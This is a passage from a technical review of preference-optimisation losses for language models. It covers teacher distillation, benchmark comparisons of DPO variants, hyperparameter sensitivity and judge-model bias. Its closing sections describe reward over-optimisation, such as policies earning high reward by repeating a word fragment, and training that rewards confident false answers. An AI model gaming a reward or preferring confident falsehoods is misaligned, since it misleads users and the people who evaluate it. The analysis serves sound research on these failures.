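
and the loss is −log sigmoid of the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. With b2 = 0 this is ordinary DPO. With b1 = 0 the teacher simply replaces the reference model.

At the first step, the policy equals the reference and the margin is −b2 × t, where t measures how much more strongly the teacher favours the chosen response than the reference does. If t is 100 and b2 is 0.01, the margin starts at −1 and the weight at 0.73. Ordinary DPO would start every pair at a weight of 0.5, but here the pairs on which teacher and student differ most get the largest first updates.

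Zhang and colleagues trained on 49,839 user prompts. They used Vicuna 7B as the teacher for copies of it with 20% or 50% of the parameters pruned, and Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher for the other students. Each cell gives the win rate against text-davinci-003 on the original AlpacaEval, followed by wins minus losses against the teacher on 300 held-out prompts.

| Student | Ordinary DPO | Teacher replaces reference | Teacher and reference |
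|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, 20% removed | 50.9 / −31.0 | 53.7 / −9.0 | 54.0 / −7.3 |
| Vicuna 7B, 50% removed | 12.3 / −73.6 | 11.3 / −77.0 | 12.9 / −68.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78.9 / 0.7 | 78.9 / −5.0 | 81.5 / 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 42.3 / −63.3 | 43.4 / −48.7 | 45.1 / −55.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 65.3 / −36.3 | 64.1 / −39.3 | 65.7 / −36.0 |

All three columns use the same teacher and the same way of building pairs, so comparing them shows what the teacher's probabilities add to its text. On AlpacaEval, the full method beats DPO by 0.4 to 3.1 points, and each score has a standard error of 1 to 2 points. The full method also has one more setting to tune. The clearest evidence that the probabilities help comes from the held-out prompts, where the full method beats DPO by 24 points for the lightly pruned Vicuna and 13 for the larger Qwen student. Dropping the reference model worsened results where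 the student and teacher differed most, as with the heavily pruned Vicuna and the Llama student. When the DPO loss included an ordinary penalty for differing from the teacher's token probabilities, results improved in some cases and worsened in others.

Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, take a different signal from the teacher, which has already gone through DPO. Their method, TVKD, computes a value for the text so far:

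V = b × log(sum over possible next tokens of exp(score / b))

where the scores are the teacher's raw outputs before it turns them into probabilities. V is high when many promising continuations exist. Each token earns a bonus equal to the change in V. Over a whole response the changes add up to the final V minus the V of the prompt, and since both responses share the prompt, the loss becomes

−log sigmoid(beta × [log policy(chosen) − log policy(rejected)] − a × [V(end of chosen) − V(end of rejected)])

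This has the form of offset DPO, with the offset coming from the teacher's V. The label stays hard, and the pair gets more weight when V favours the chosen response.

Kwon and colleagues cite a theorem on reward shaping to argue that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The theorem requires V to be the same at the end of every response, in which case the two final values cancel and the method reduces to DPO. If the final values differ, the policy's margin settles at the true margin plus the offset, so the teacher does change the solution.

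In the main experiment, the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama and the student a 1-billion-parameter one, trained on two small preference datasets. GPT-4o-mini graded their MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10. The student scored 3.97 and 3.98 with TVKD and 3.70 and 3.77 with DPO, while the teachers scored 5.74 and 5.63. Kwon and colleagues also reran the distillation of reward margins, which scored below DPO on both datasets on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and a reward model. They ran it as a baseline for another method, though, so they may not have used its best settings.

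It is unclear why TVKD works. Kwon and colleagues report that the summed bonuses identify the preferred response in 25.8% of cases, compared with 19.6% for log-probabilities. If this is accuracy on pairs, as their description suggests, the bonuses do worse than chance, and the offset usually favors the rejected response. Such an offset lets a pair stop contributing to training sooner, so TVKD may work more by limiting training on each pair than by supplying finer preferences. Reversing the sign of the offset, or shuffling the offsets between pairs, would test this. The researchers did not try weak or mismatched teachers, and they warn that a badly estimated V could interfere with learning.

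### Distributions over several responses

With more than two responses to a prompt, a teacher can give a probability to each. Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, compares that distribution q with one built from the student's log-ratios:

p = softmax(log(policy / anchor) / T)

The softmax turns the values into probabilities. The anchor is a reference policy, fixed or updated during training, and T controls how far the student may move from it. Minimizing the divergence between q and p pushes each response's log-probability by (q − p) / T, the same rule as for a soft-labelled pair. With two responses and a frozen reference, this is soft-label DPO with beta = 1/T.

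Under ideal conditions, the student's probabilities become proportional to anchor × q^T. Using one teacher as both anchor and target is risky because the student's probabilities then become proportional to the teacher's raised to the power 1 + T. At T = 1, a teacher that splits 70 to 30 between two responses produces a student that splits about 84 to 16. Wang warns of this sharpening and suggests a small T or extra regularization. Taking the anchor from the student's starting point avoids the sharpening.

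Wang reports gains of 12 to 93% over DPO in 12 settings with noisy preferences, and the versions that compare whole lists were best in 11 of them. The 93% gain is relative, from 0.375 to 0.725 on a measure of the probability given to winning responses. But Wang describes standard DPO as having a uniform anchor, which would remove the reference model DPO normally includes. If the baseline follows that description, part of the gain comes from the reference model.

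The evidence on distillation comes from simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a running task, a student with a fixed anchor earned a return of 279.3, compared with −309.0 for ordinary distillation. On Hopper, a student with a moving anchor reached 73% of the teacher's performance. These results are weak evidence about language models, because a robot's policy chooses among movements at each moment, while a preference dataset covers only a handful of the enormous number of possible responses.

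Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, test a distribution over complete rankings on language models. Their method, Preference-Aligned Distillation (PAD), works as follows:

1. The student writes four responses to a prompt.
2. The teacher scores each one by its average log-probability per token.
3. The teacher also sees all four as options in a multiple-choice question. The final score is 0.2 times the average log-probability plus 0.8 times the logarithm of the option's probability.
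4. The scores determine a probability for each of the 24 possible rankings, and the student's own average log-probabilities do the same.
5. Training reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between the two distributions.

The ranking probabilities come from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry. The model picks the first-place response with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled score, then picks second place the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. If three responses have exponentials of 4, 2 and 1, the most probable ranking has a chance of 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%, but training on that ranking alone would treat it as certain.

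The number of possible rankings grows so fast with the number of responses that Gu and colleagues split larger sets into rounds. Training in three rounds of four responses took 20% less computing time than one round of twelve, and the resulting model scored about a point higher on AlpacaEval 2.

### Softer targets or a stronger teacher

Gu and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's top ranking alone, using the same teacher and way of generating responses. Comparing the two versions nearly isolates the effect of soft targets, although their losses also differ. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 taught a 2-billion-parameter one, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama taught a 3-billion-parameter one. The win rates are percentages, as judged by a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

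| Student and target | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, top ranking | 46.1 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| Gemma 2B, all rankings | 49.6 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B, top ranking | 32.7 | 45.2 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3B, all rankings | 33.6 | 46.7 | 62.2 |

The soft version scores higher in every row, and also on MT-Bench and the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate. Only Gemma's 3.5-point gain on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 looks larger than the uncertainty of a single run.

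Improving the teacher's scores mattered more than using soft targets. The Gemma student started at 39.5% on the same benchmark. Without the multiple-choice question, it reached 40.4% with the top ranking (hard targets) and 41.6% with all rankings (soft targets). Adding the question raised the hard version by 5.8 points and the soft version by 8.0. The advantage of soft targets therefore grew from 1.2 points to 3.5, which is consistent with the idea that a student can use a teacher's degrees of confidence only when they are informative. Gu and colleagues call the multiple-choice step calibration, but they did not check whether the resulting probabilities match the shares of people who prefer each response.

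Changing the teacher had the largest effect. When Gemma 9B replaced Llama 8B as the teacher of the 3-billion-parameter Llama student, the length-controlled win rate rose from 33.6% to 52.0%. Soft targets added 0.9 points with the weaker teacher and 1.5 with the stronger one. Ordinary DPO with hard labels from Gemma reached 49.4%, about 16 points more than the full soft method with the Llama teacher. When a study introduces soft targets and a better teacher together, readers could easily attribute the gain to the wrong change.

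A stronger teacher does not always help. When Zhang and colleagues taught the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student with models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter teacher gave the best results, whether or not the loss included the teacher's probabilities. They suggest that the largest teacher's text was too different from what the student would write, while the smallest teacher's answers were too often no better than the student's own. Because their teacher also writes the chosen responses, its size changes the training text as well as the targets. In PAD, the student writes all the responses, which may be why the student could benefit from a teacher from another model family.

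## Whether these methods improve alignment

Most of the evidence for reweighted losses comes from their inventors, who compared each method with a few baselines on models and data they chose. Independent researchers have since compared many losses using the same training code and found smaller differences. Their comparisons also have flaws, and nearly all measure either accuracy in maths or the preferences of a judge model, though a model can do well on both and still be unsafe or dishonest.

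### Twenty losses on one maths test

Li (2026) ran the widest test of DPO variants in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* Li built a framework called OXRL that keeps the model, data and optimizer the same and changes only the loss. Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each with different random seeds. The preference pairs came from model-written answers to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, and Li measured accuracy on its 1,319 test problems.

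With 19 comparisons, the usual 5% threshold produces about one false positive on average. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, and required a p-value below 0.0026.

| Loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
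| SPPO | 52.60 | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16 | 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.43 | 1.57 | +1.67 | 0.219 |
| GPO | 50.98 | 2.41 | +1.21 | 0.437 |
| Robust DPO | 50.89 | 2.13 | +1.12 | 0.444 |
| cDPO | 50.72 | 1.89 | +0.96 | 0.492 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.621 |
| Hinge | 49.87 | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.945 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| ODPO | 48.37 | 3.20 | −1.39 | 0.453 |
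| APO | 48.07 | 2.73 | −1.70 | 0.318 |
| EXO | 47.52 | 2.92 | −2.24 | 0.215 |
| FocalPO | 47.04 | 3.27 | −2.73 | 0.169 |
| RDPO | 46.79 | 2.47 | −2.97 | 0.084 |
| Beta-DPO | 45.75 | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.115 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

No alternative beat DPO at the corrected significance threshold, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss changes the score by about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size. But the averages differ by 12 points even without SimPO, so it seems more likely that the results are too noisy to compare the losses than that the losses perform equally well.

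### What five runs can detect

Li writes that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point or more, or 0.8 standard deviations. But in the table, DPO's standard deviation is 2.27 points, so 1 point is only 0.44 standard deviations. If both methods vary as much as DPO, a standard power calculation shows that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.6 points at the 5% threshold, or about 8 points at the corrected threshold. Detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations with the same probability would take about 26 runs per method, even without the correction.

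ORPO and DPOP would therefore probably have failed the test even if their 4-point gains are real. The uncorrected 95% confidence intervals for the difference from DPO are −6.9 to +1.5 points for FocalPO, −9.3 to +1.3 for beta-DPO, and −2.1 to +4.3 for robust DPO. These intervals are evidence against a large gain from FocalPO or beta-DPO in this setup, but they don't show that either method is equivalent to DPO.

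Even these intervals may be wrong, because Li found a bug after the runs. The random seed never reached the component that shuffles the training data, so runs that should have differed saw the same data in the same order. Twelve of the 20 methods finished with exactly the same loss in all five runs. Li tested the models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so identical models should have had identical accuracy. Yet the accuracy of every method in the table has a standard deviation of at least 0.6, and the source of that variation is unclear.

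After fixing the bug, Li retrained DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO with three seeds each, but not FocalPO, beta-DPO or robust DPO. All three IPO runs beat all three DPO runs, averaging 52.2% against 49.1% for DPO. This is some evidence that a reshaped loss can help a small model on this task. At 7 billion parameters, DPO did better than IPO, with 83.9% against 81.4%.

### Default settings and an easy kind of label

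Li ran the variants at default settings, which may explain the worst result. SimPO's margin is beta times the difference in average log-probability per token, and Li used a beta of 0.1 with a target margin of 0.5. To reach that target, the policy would have to make the chosen response's tokens about 150 times as probable as the rejected one's, on average. No pair is likely to reach it, so every pair keeps contributing to the gradient with nearly equal weight. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) searched betas from 1 to 2.5 for SimPO.

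The beta-DPO runs were very unstable, possibly because the batches were small. Beta-DPO adjusts beta to the average margin of a batch, and Li's batches held 8 prompts, processed one at a time. An average over 8 pairs fluctuates far more than one over 64. If the code sets beta at each single-prompt step, every pair gets its own beta, and that version failed in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

Most weighting methods also had little to correct in this data. A school maths answer is right or wrong, so the pairs probably include few near-ties or doubtful labels. The two leading methods, ORPO and DPOP, both help keep the probability of the chosen response from falling. ORPO adds ordinary fine-tuning on that response, and DPOP adds a penalty when its probability falls. Fine-tuning alone on GSM8K's own solutions reached 54.4% at this model size, ahead of DPO, so ORPO and DPOP may owe their lead to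 imitation rather than to how they compare responses.

SimPO's rank depended heavily on the model and the scoring. It came last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. These scores counted only answers in a set format. When the right number counted in any format, the 7-billion-parameter SimPO model scored 81.0% and the DPO model 85.0%.

### Comparisons that tune each loss

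*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight losses more fairly by tuning each over at least six values of beta and four learning rates. It used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and repeated part of the work on Mistral 7B. After tuning, every loss did about as well as DPO or worse. Performance depended mainly on whether a loss compares the two responses with each other, as DPO, IPO and SimPO do, or raises or lowers the probability of each response separately. This fits the Skywork reward-model results, where the loss that scored responses separately did worst.

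A tuned comparison on GSM8K also weakens the case for ORPO. In *PORT: Preference Optimization on Reasoning Traces* (unrelated to the token-weighting method called PORT), Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter Falcon model on correct reasoning steps paired with copies whose digits they had changed at random. DPO scored 58.9%, IPO 56.4%, ORPO 55.4% and KTO 54.6%, so the methods that beat DPO in Li's table scored below it here. Each figure is a single score with a standard error of about 1.4 points. In another version, a weaker model wrote the rejected steps, some of which could have been correct. Robust DPO, which is designed for pairs that may be mislabeled, brought no improvement.

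Ahrabian and colleagues compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on safety data and used a reward model to score its answers to Anthropic's prompts. The best versions of the three methods scored within 0.05 points of each other, with DPO at 1.6. Their answers differed more in length. DPO's averaged 120 tokens, while LN-DPO's were 16% shorter and SimPO's were 23% shorter.

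SimPO and LN-DPO weight pairs differently at the first step. Suppose beta is 2, SimPO's target is 1, and the reference model's average log-probability per token favours the chosen response by 0.5 in one pair and the rejected response by 0.5 in another. SimPO gives these pairs weights of 0.50 and 0.88, while LN-DPO gives both 0.50. Extra weight on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly therefore made little difference to the best result, at least in this experiment.

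Good settings are harder to find for DPO than for SimPO. When the comparison used the model at the 75th percentile of each method's search, DPO won 44% of comparisons with SimPO, down from 48% when it used each method's best model. A developer who can do only a few training runs may therefore gain from changing the loss, even if the best possible results are equal.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 algorithms, many of them forms of reinforcement learning, in more than 3,500 runs. Each algorithm got the same budget, a grid of three values for each of three settings. The table gives the win rates, in percent, of models trained with four preference losses against the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model they started from. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model judged responses to 200 prompts per comparison, so each win rate has a standard error of about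 3.5 percentage points.

| Loss | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO (squared loss) | 69 | 51 |
| GPO | 64 | 49 |
| SLiC (hinge loss) | 48 | 52 |

The squared loss matched DPO on one task and did much worse on the other, and the hinge loss barely improved on the starting model, if at all. But Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, so if they trained the other losses on a fixed dataset, fresh data could explain part of DPO's advantage.

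None of these four comparisons includes focal loss, beta-DPO or weights based on ratings. The main evidence for most weighting schemes is still their inventors' own experiments.

### How much tuning can hide

The settings of plain DPO matter more than most changes to its loss. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters over a grid of learning rates and betas. For the 4-billion-parameter models, the best setting was about 295 Elo points above the worst, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's gain over the model before preference training was 176 points, a 73.3% win rate, and the worst settings scored below that starting model.

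A new loss that wins 55% of comparisons with DPO leads it by 35 Elo points, about an eighth of the range between good and bad settings. If researchers tune the new loss but copy DPO's settings from another paper, the difference in tuning could easily produce that lead. Copied settings are a particular problem because Mahadik and colleagues found that good settings did not carry over reliably between model sizes or datasets. Many weighting methods also change the effective beta or the overall size of the updates, so even identical settings can favour one method.

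Validation loss was a poor guide for choosing settings. On average, the setting with the lowest validation loss scored about halfway between the best and the worst on the benchmarks. Scores after 20 to 30% of training were more useful for ranking the settings, so a researcher could tune each loss separately without training every setting to completion.

### What developers use

Open recipes mostly keep the logistic loss and change the data or how they handle length. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trains eight open models, including versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and SmolLM 3, with length-normalized DPO, the loss recommended in Tülu 3, a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. This is indirect evidence of what developers do, since the paper applies the same loss to all eight models regardless of what their developers originally used.

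Length normalization is also a way of weighting pairs. Most of the eight models use a beta of 5, compared with DPO's usual 0.1, but dividing by length makes the effective beta 0.05 for two 100-token responses and 0.01 for two 500-token responses. This keeps long pairs from getting wide margins just because their log-ratios add up over more tokens.

InternLM2's 2024 reward model is the clearest case of a developer adopting a focal loss. This evidence does not show which preference losses OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use for their largest models.

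### What a win rate leaves out

A judge model's mistakes can hide a real improvement or create a false one. Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge is right 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a model that always wrote the better answer would win only 70% of comparisons, and one that did so three times in four would win 60%. But GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, won 75% of comparisons on summaries. That may be sampling error, or the judge may tend to err in favour of habits that the model picks up in training.

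Such habits are a greater risk when related models label the data and judge the results. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo is the judge in AlpacaEval 2. If both give higher ratings to confident answers with many headings, a model trained with a loss that fits the labels more closely will score higher whether or not people prefer such answers. AlpacaEval's length control removes the effect of length but not of tone or layout. Benchmarks can also disagree, as when MixDPO's Llama model beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to it on Arena-Hard.

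An easy way to check a judge's rankings is to compare them with those of a judge from another company. Mahadik and colleagues scored the same responses with a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge. The two judges' rankings of the DPO settings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, but −0.27 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, perhaps because its answers were too similar in quality to rank. This is a reason to doubt small gains on very small models, such as those of the hinge losses on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Agreement between the judges also doesn't rule out a bias they share.

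The best learning rate for chat scores can differ from the best one for other abilities. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the rate with the best chat scores was one fifth of the rate with the best average on seven fixed tests, including maths, science and following exact instructions. A loss that has the same effect as raising or lowering the learning rate could therefore improve results on AlpacaEval 2 and worsen them on GSM8K, as FocalPO did with Llama, even if it made no difference which pairs the loss emphasised.

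Most of the policies in these experiments have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and several have fewer. The ratings from HelpSteer2-Preference made no clear difference to DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model, but that is only one experiment. The rankings of losses and settings changed between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, so they may not hold for models many times larger.

### Safety and honesty

The most direct evidence on safety comes from training on deliberately corrupted labels, where weighting tokens raised the share of safe answers by more than 10 points over DPO. Geometric averaging of soft labels improved harmlessness slightly, but the teacher model also judged the answers. Ahrabian and colleagues also trained on safety data, but they measured the results with a single reward-model score, which cannot distinguish a safer answer from a more helpful one.

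Reward-model experiments often report accuracy on safety pairs, but a policy trained on an accurate reward model's scores may still write a worse response than either one in a pair. The results above also do not show whether reweighted models resist users who try to talk them into harmful answers, or whether they refuse harmless requests more often. A method could raise the share of safe answers by refusing more, so a safety test needs to measure both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests.

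The main measure of honesty is TruthfulQA, on which FocalPO scored somewhat higher than DPO. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but it doesn't measure whether the model admits uncertainty, invents sources or describes its own actions truthfully.

Weighting could affect a model's honesty when annotators miss factual errors. If a labeller prefers a confident false answer to a cautious true one, and the policy still favours the true one, the pair counts as misranked. Focal loss raises the pair's share of the gradient, so the policy learns to prefer the false answer faster. A method that lowers the weight of labels that contradict the policy would protect the true answer here, but would do harm if the policy favoured the false answer and the label was right. Testing this would require pairs with verified facts and a known rate of convincing errors, which general preference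 datasets do not provide.

### Reward over-optimization

A policy over-optimizes a reward when its score keeps rising while the quality the score is meant to measure falls. In extreme cases, Spangher and colleagues saw policies earn high rewards while repeating themselves. One printed example is a single word fragment repeated over and over. They recommend checking both reward curves and win rates, because the reward alone can hide this kind of collapse.

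A model's KL divergence from its starting model gives an early sign of unwanted changes. In Ahrabian and colleagues' experiment, this divergence was 26% lower for the best LN-DPO model than for the best DPO model, at about the same score. For SimPO it was 21% lower than for DPO, even though SimPO's loss has no reference model. A smaller divergence at the same score leaves less room for unwanted changes, but it does not prove that none occurred.

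Several weighting methods move the policy further from the reference model. A rated gap inside the sigmoid raises the target margin, and so does the amplification in Margin-Adaptive DPO. A single win rate is therefore not enough to determine whether such a method uses the data better or only moves the policy further in the same direction. The experiments with labelled ties handled this well by comparing methods at many distances from the reference model. Adding human ratings, or a judge unrelated to the training labels, would show the distance at which quality starts to fall for each loss.

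### Minority preferences

Preference training can nearly silence a large minority even when every label is honest and the model fits the data perfectly. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the best policy under RLHF or DPO for two possible responses. Each response's probability is proportional to

reference(response) × share^(1/beta)

where the share is the proportion of people who prefer it. If the reference model finds both responses equally likely and people split 60 to 40, a beta of 0.1 gives the majority's response 98.3% of the probability. At a beta of 1 the policy would match the 60 to 40 split, but it would also stay much closer to the reference model on questions where one answer is clearly better.

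Weights that depend on the label can make this worse. Once a policy has learned the majority view, a minority vote contradicts it just as a flipped label does. If a noise-correcting method gives minority votes half the weight of majority votes, the majority's odds double from 1.5 to 3. At a beta of 0.1, the minority's response then appears about once in 59,000 answers.

Focal loss with g = 2 instead shrinks the margin, and the majority's response gets about 82%. Ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.27 would have the same effect on this pair, so a developer who wants to preserve minority answers does not need a new loss.

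UltraFeedback cannot show how these methods affect minorities, because one judge model rated all its responses. Datasets that include only the majority's choice have the same limitation. To measure the effect, researchers would need several labels per pair, a record of which group each annotator belongs to, and separate win rates for each group.
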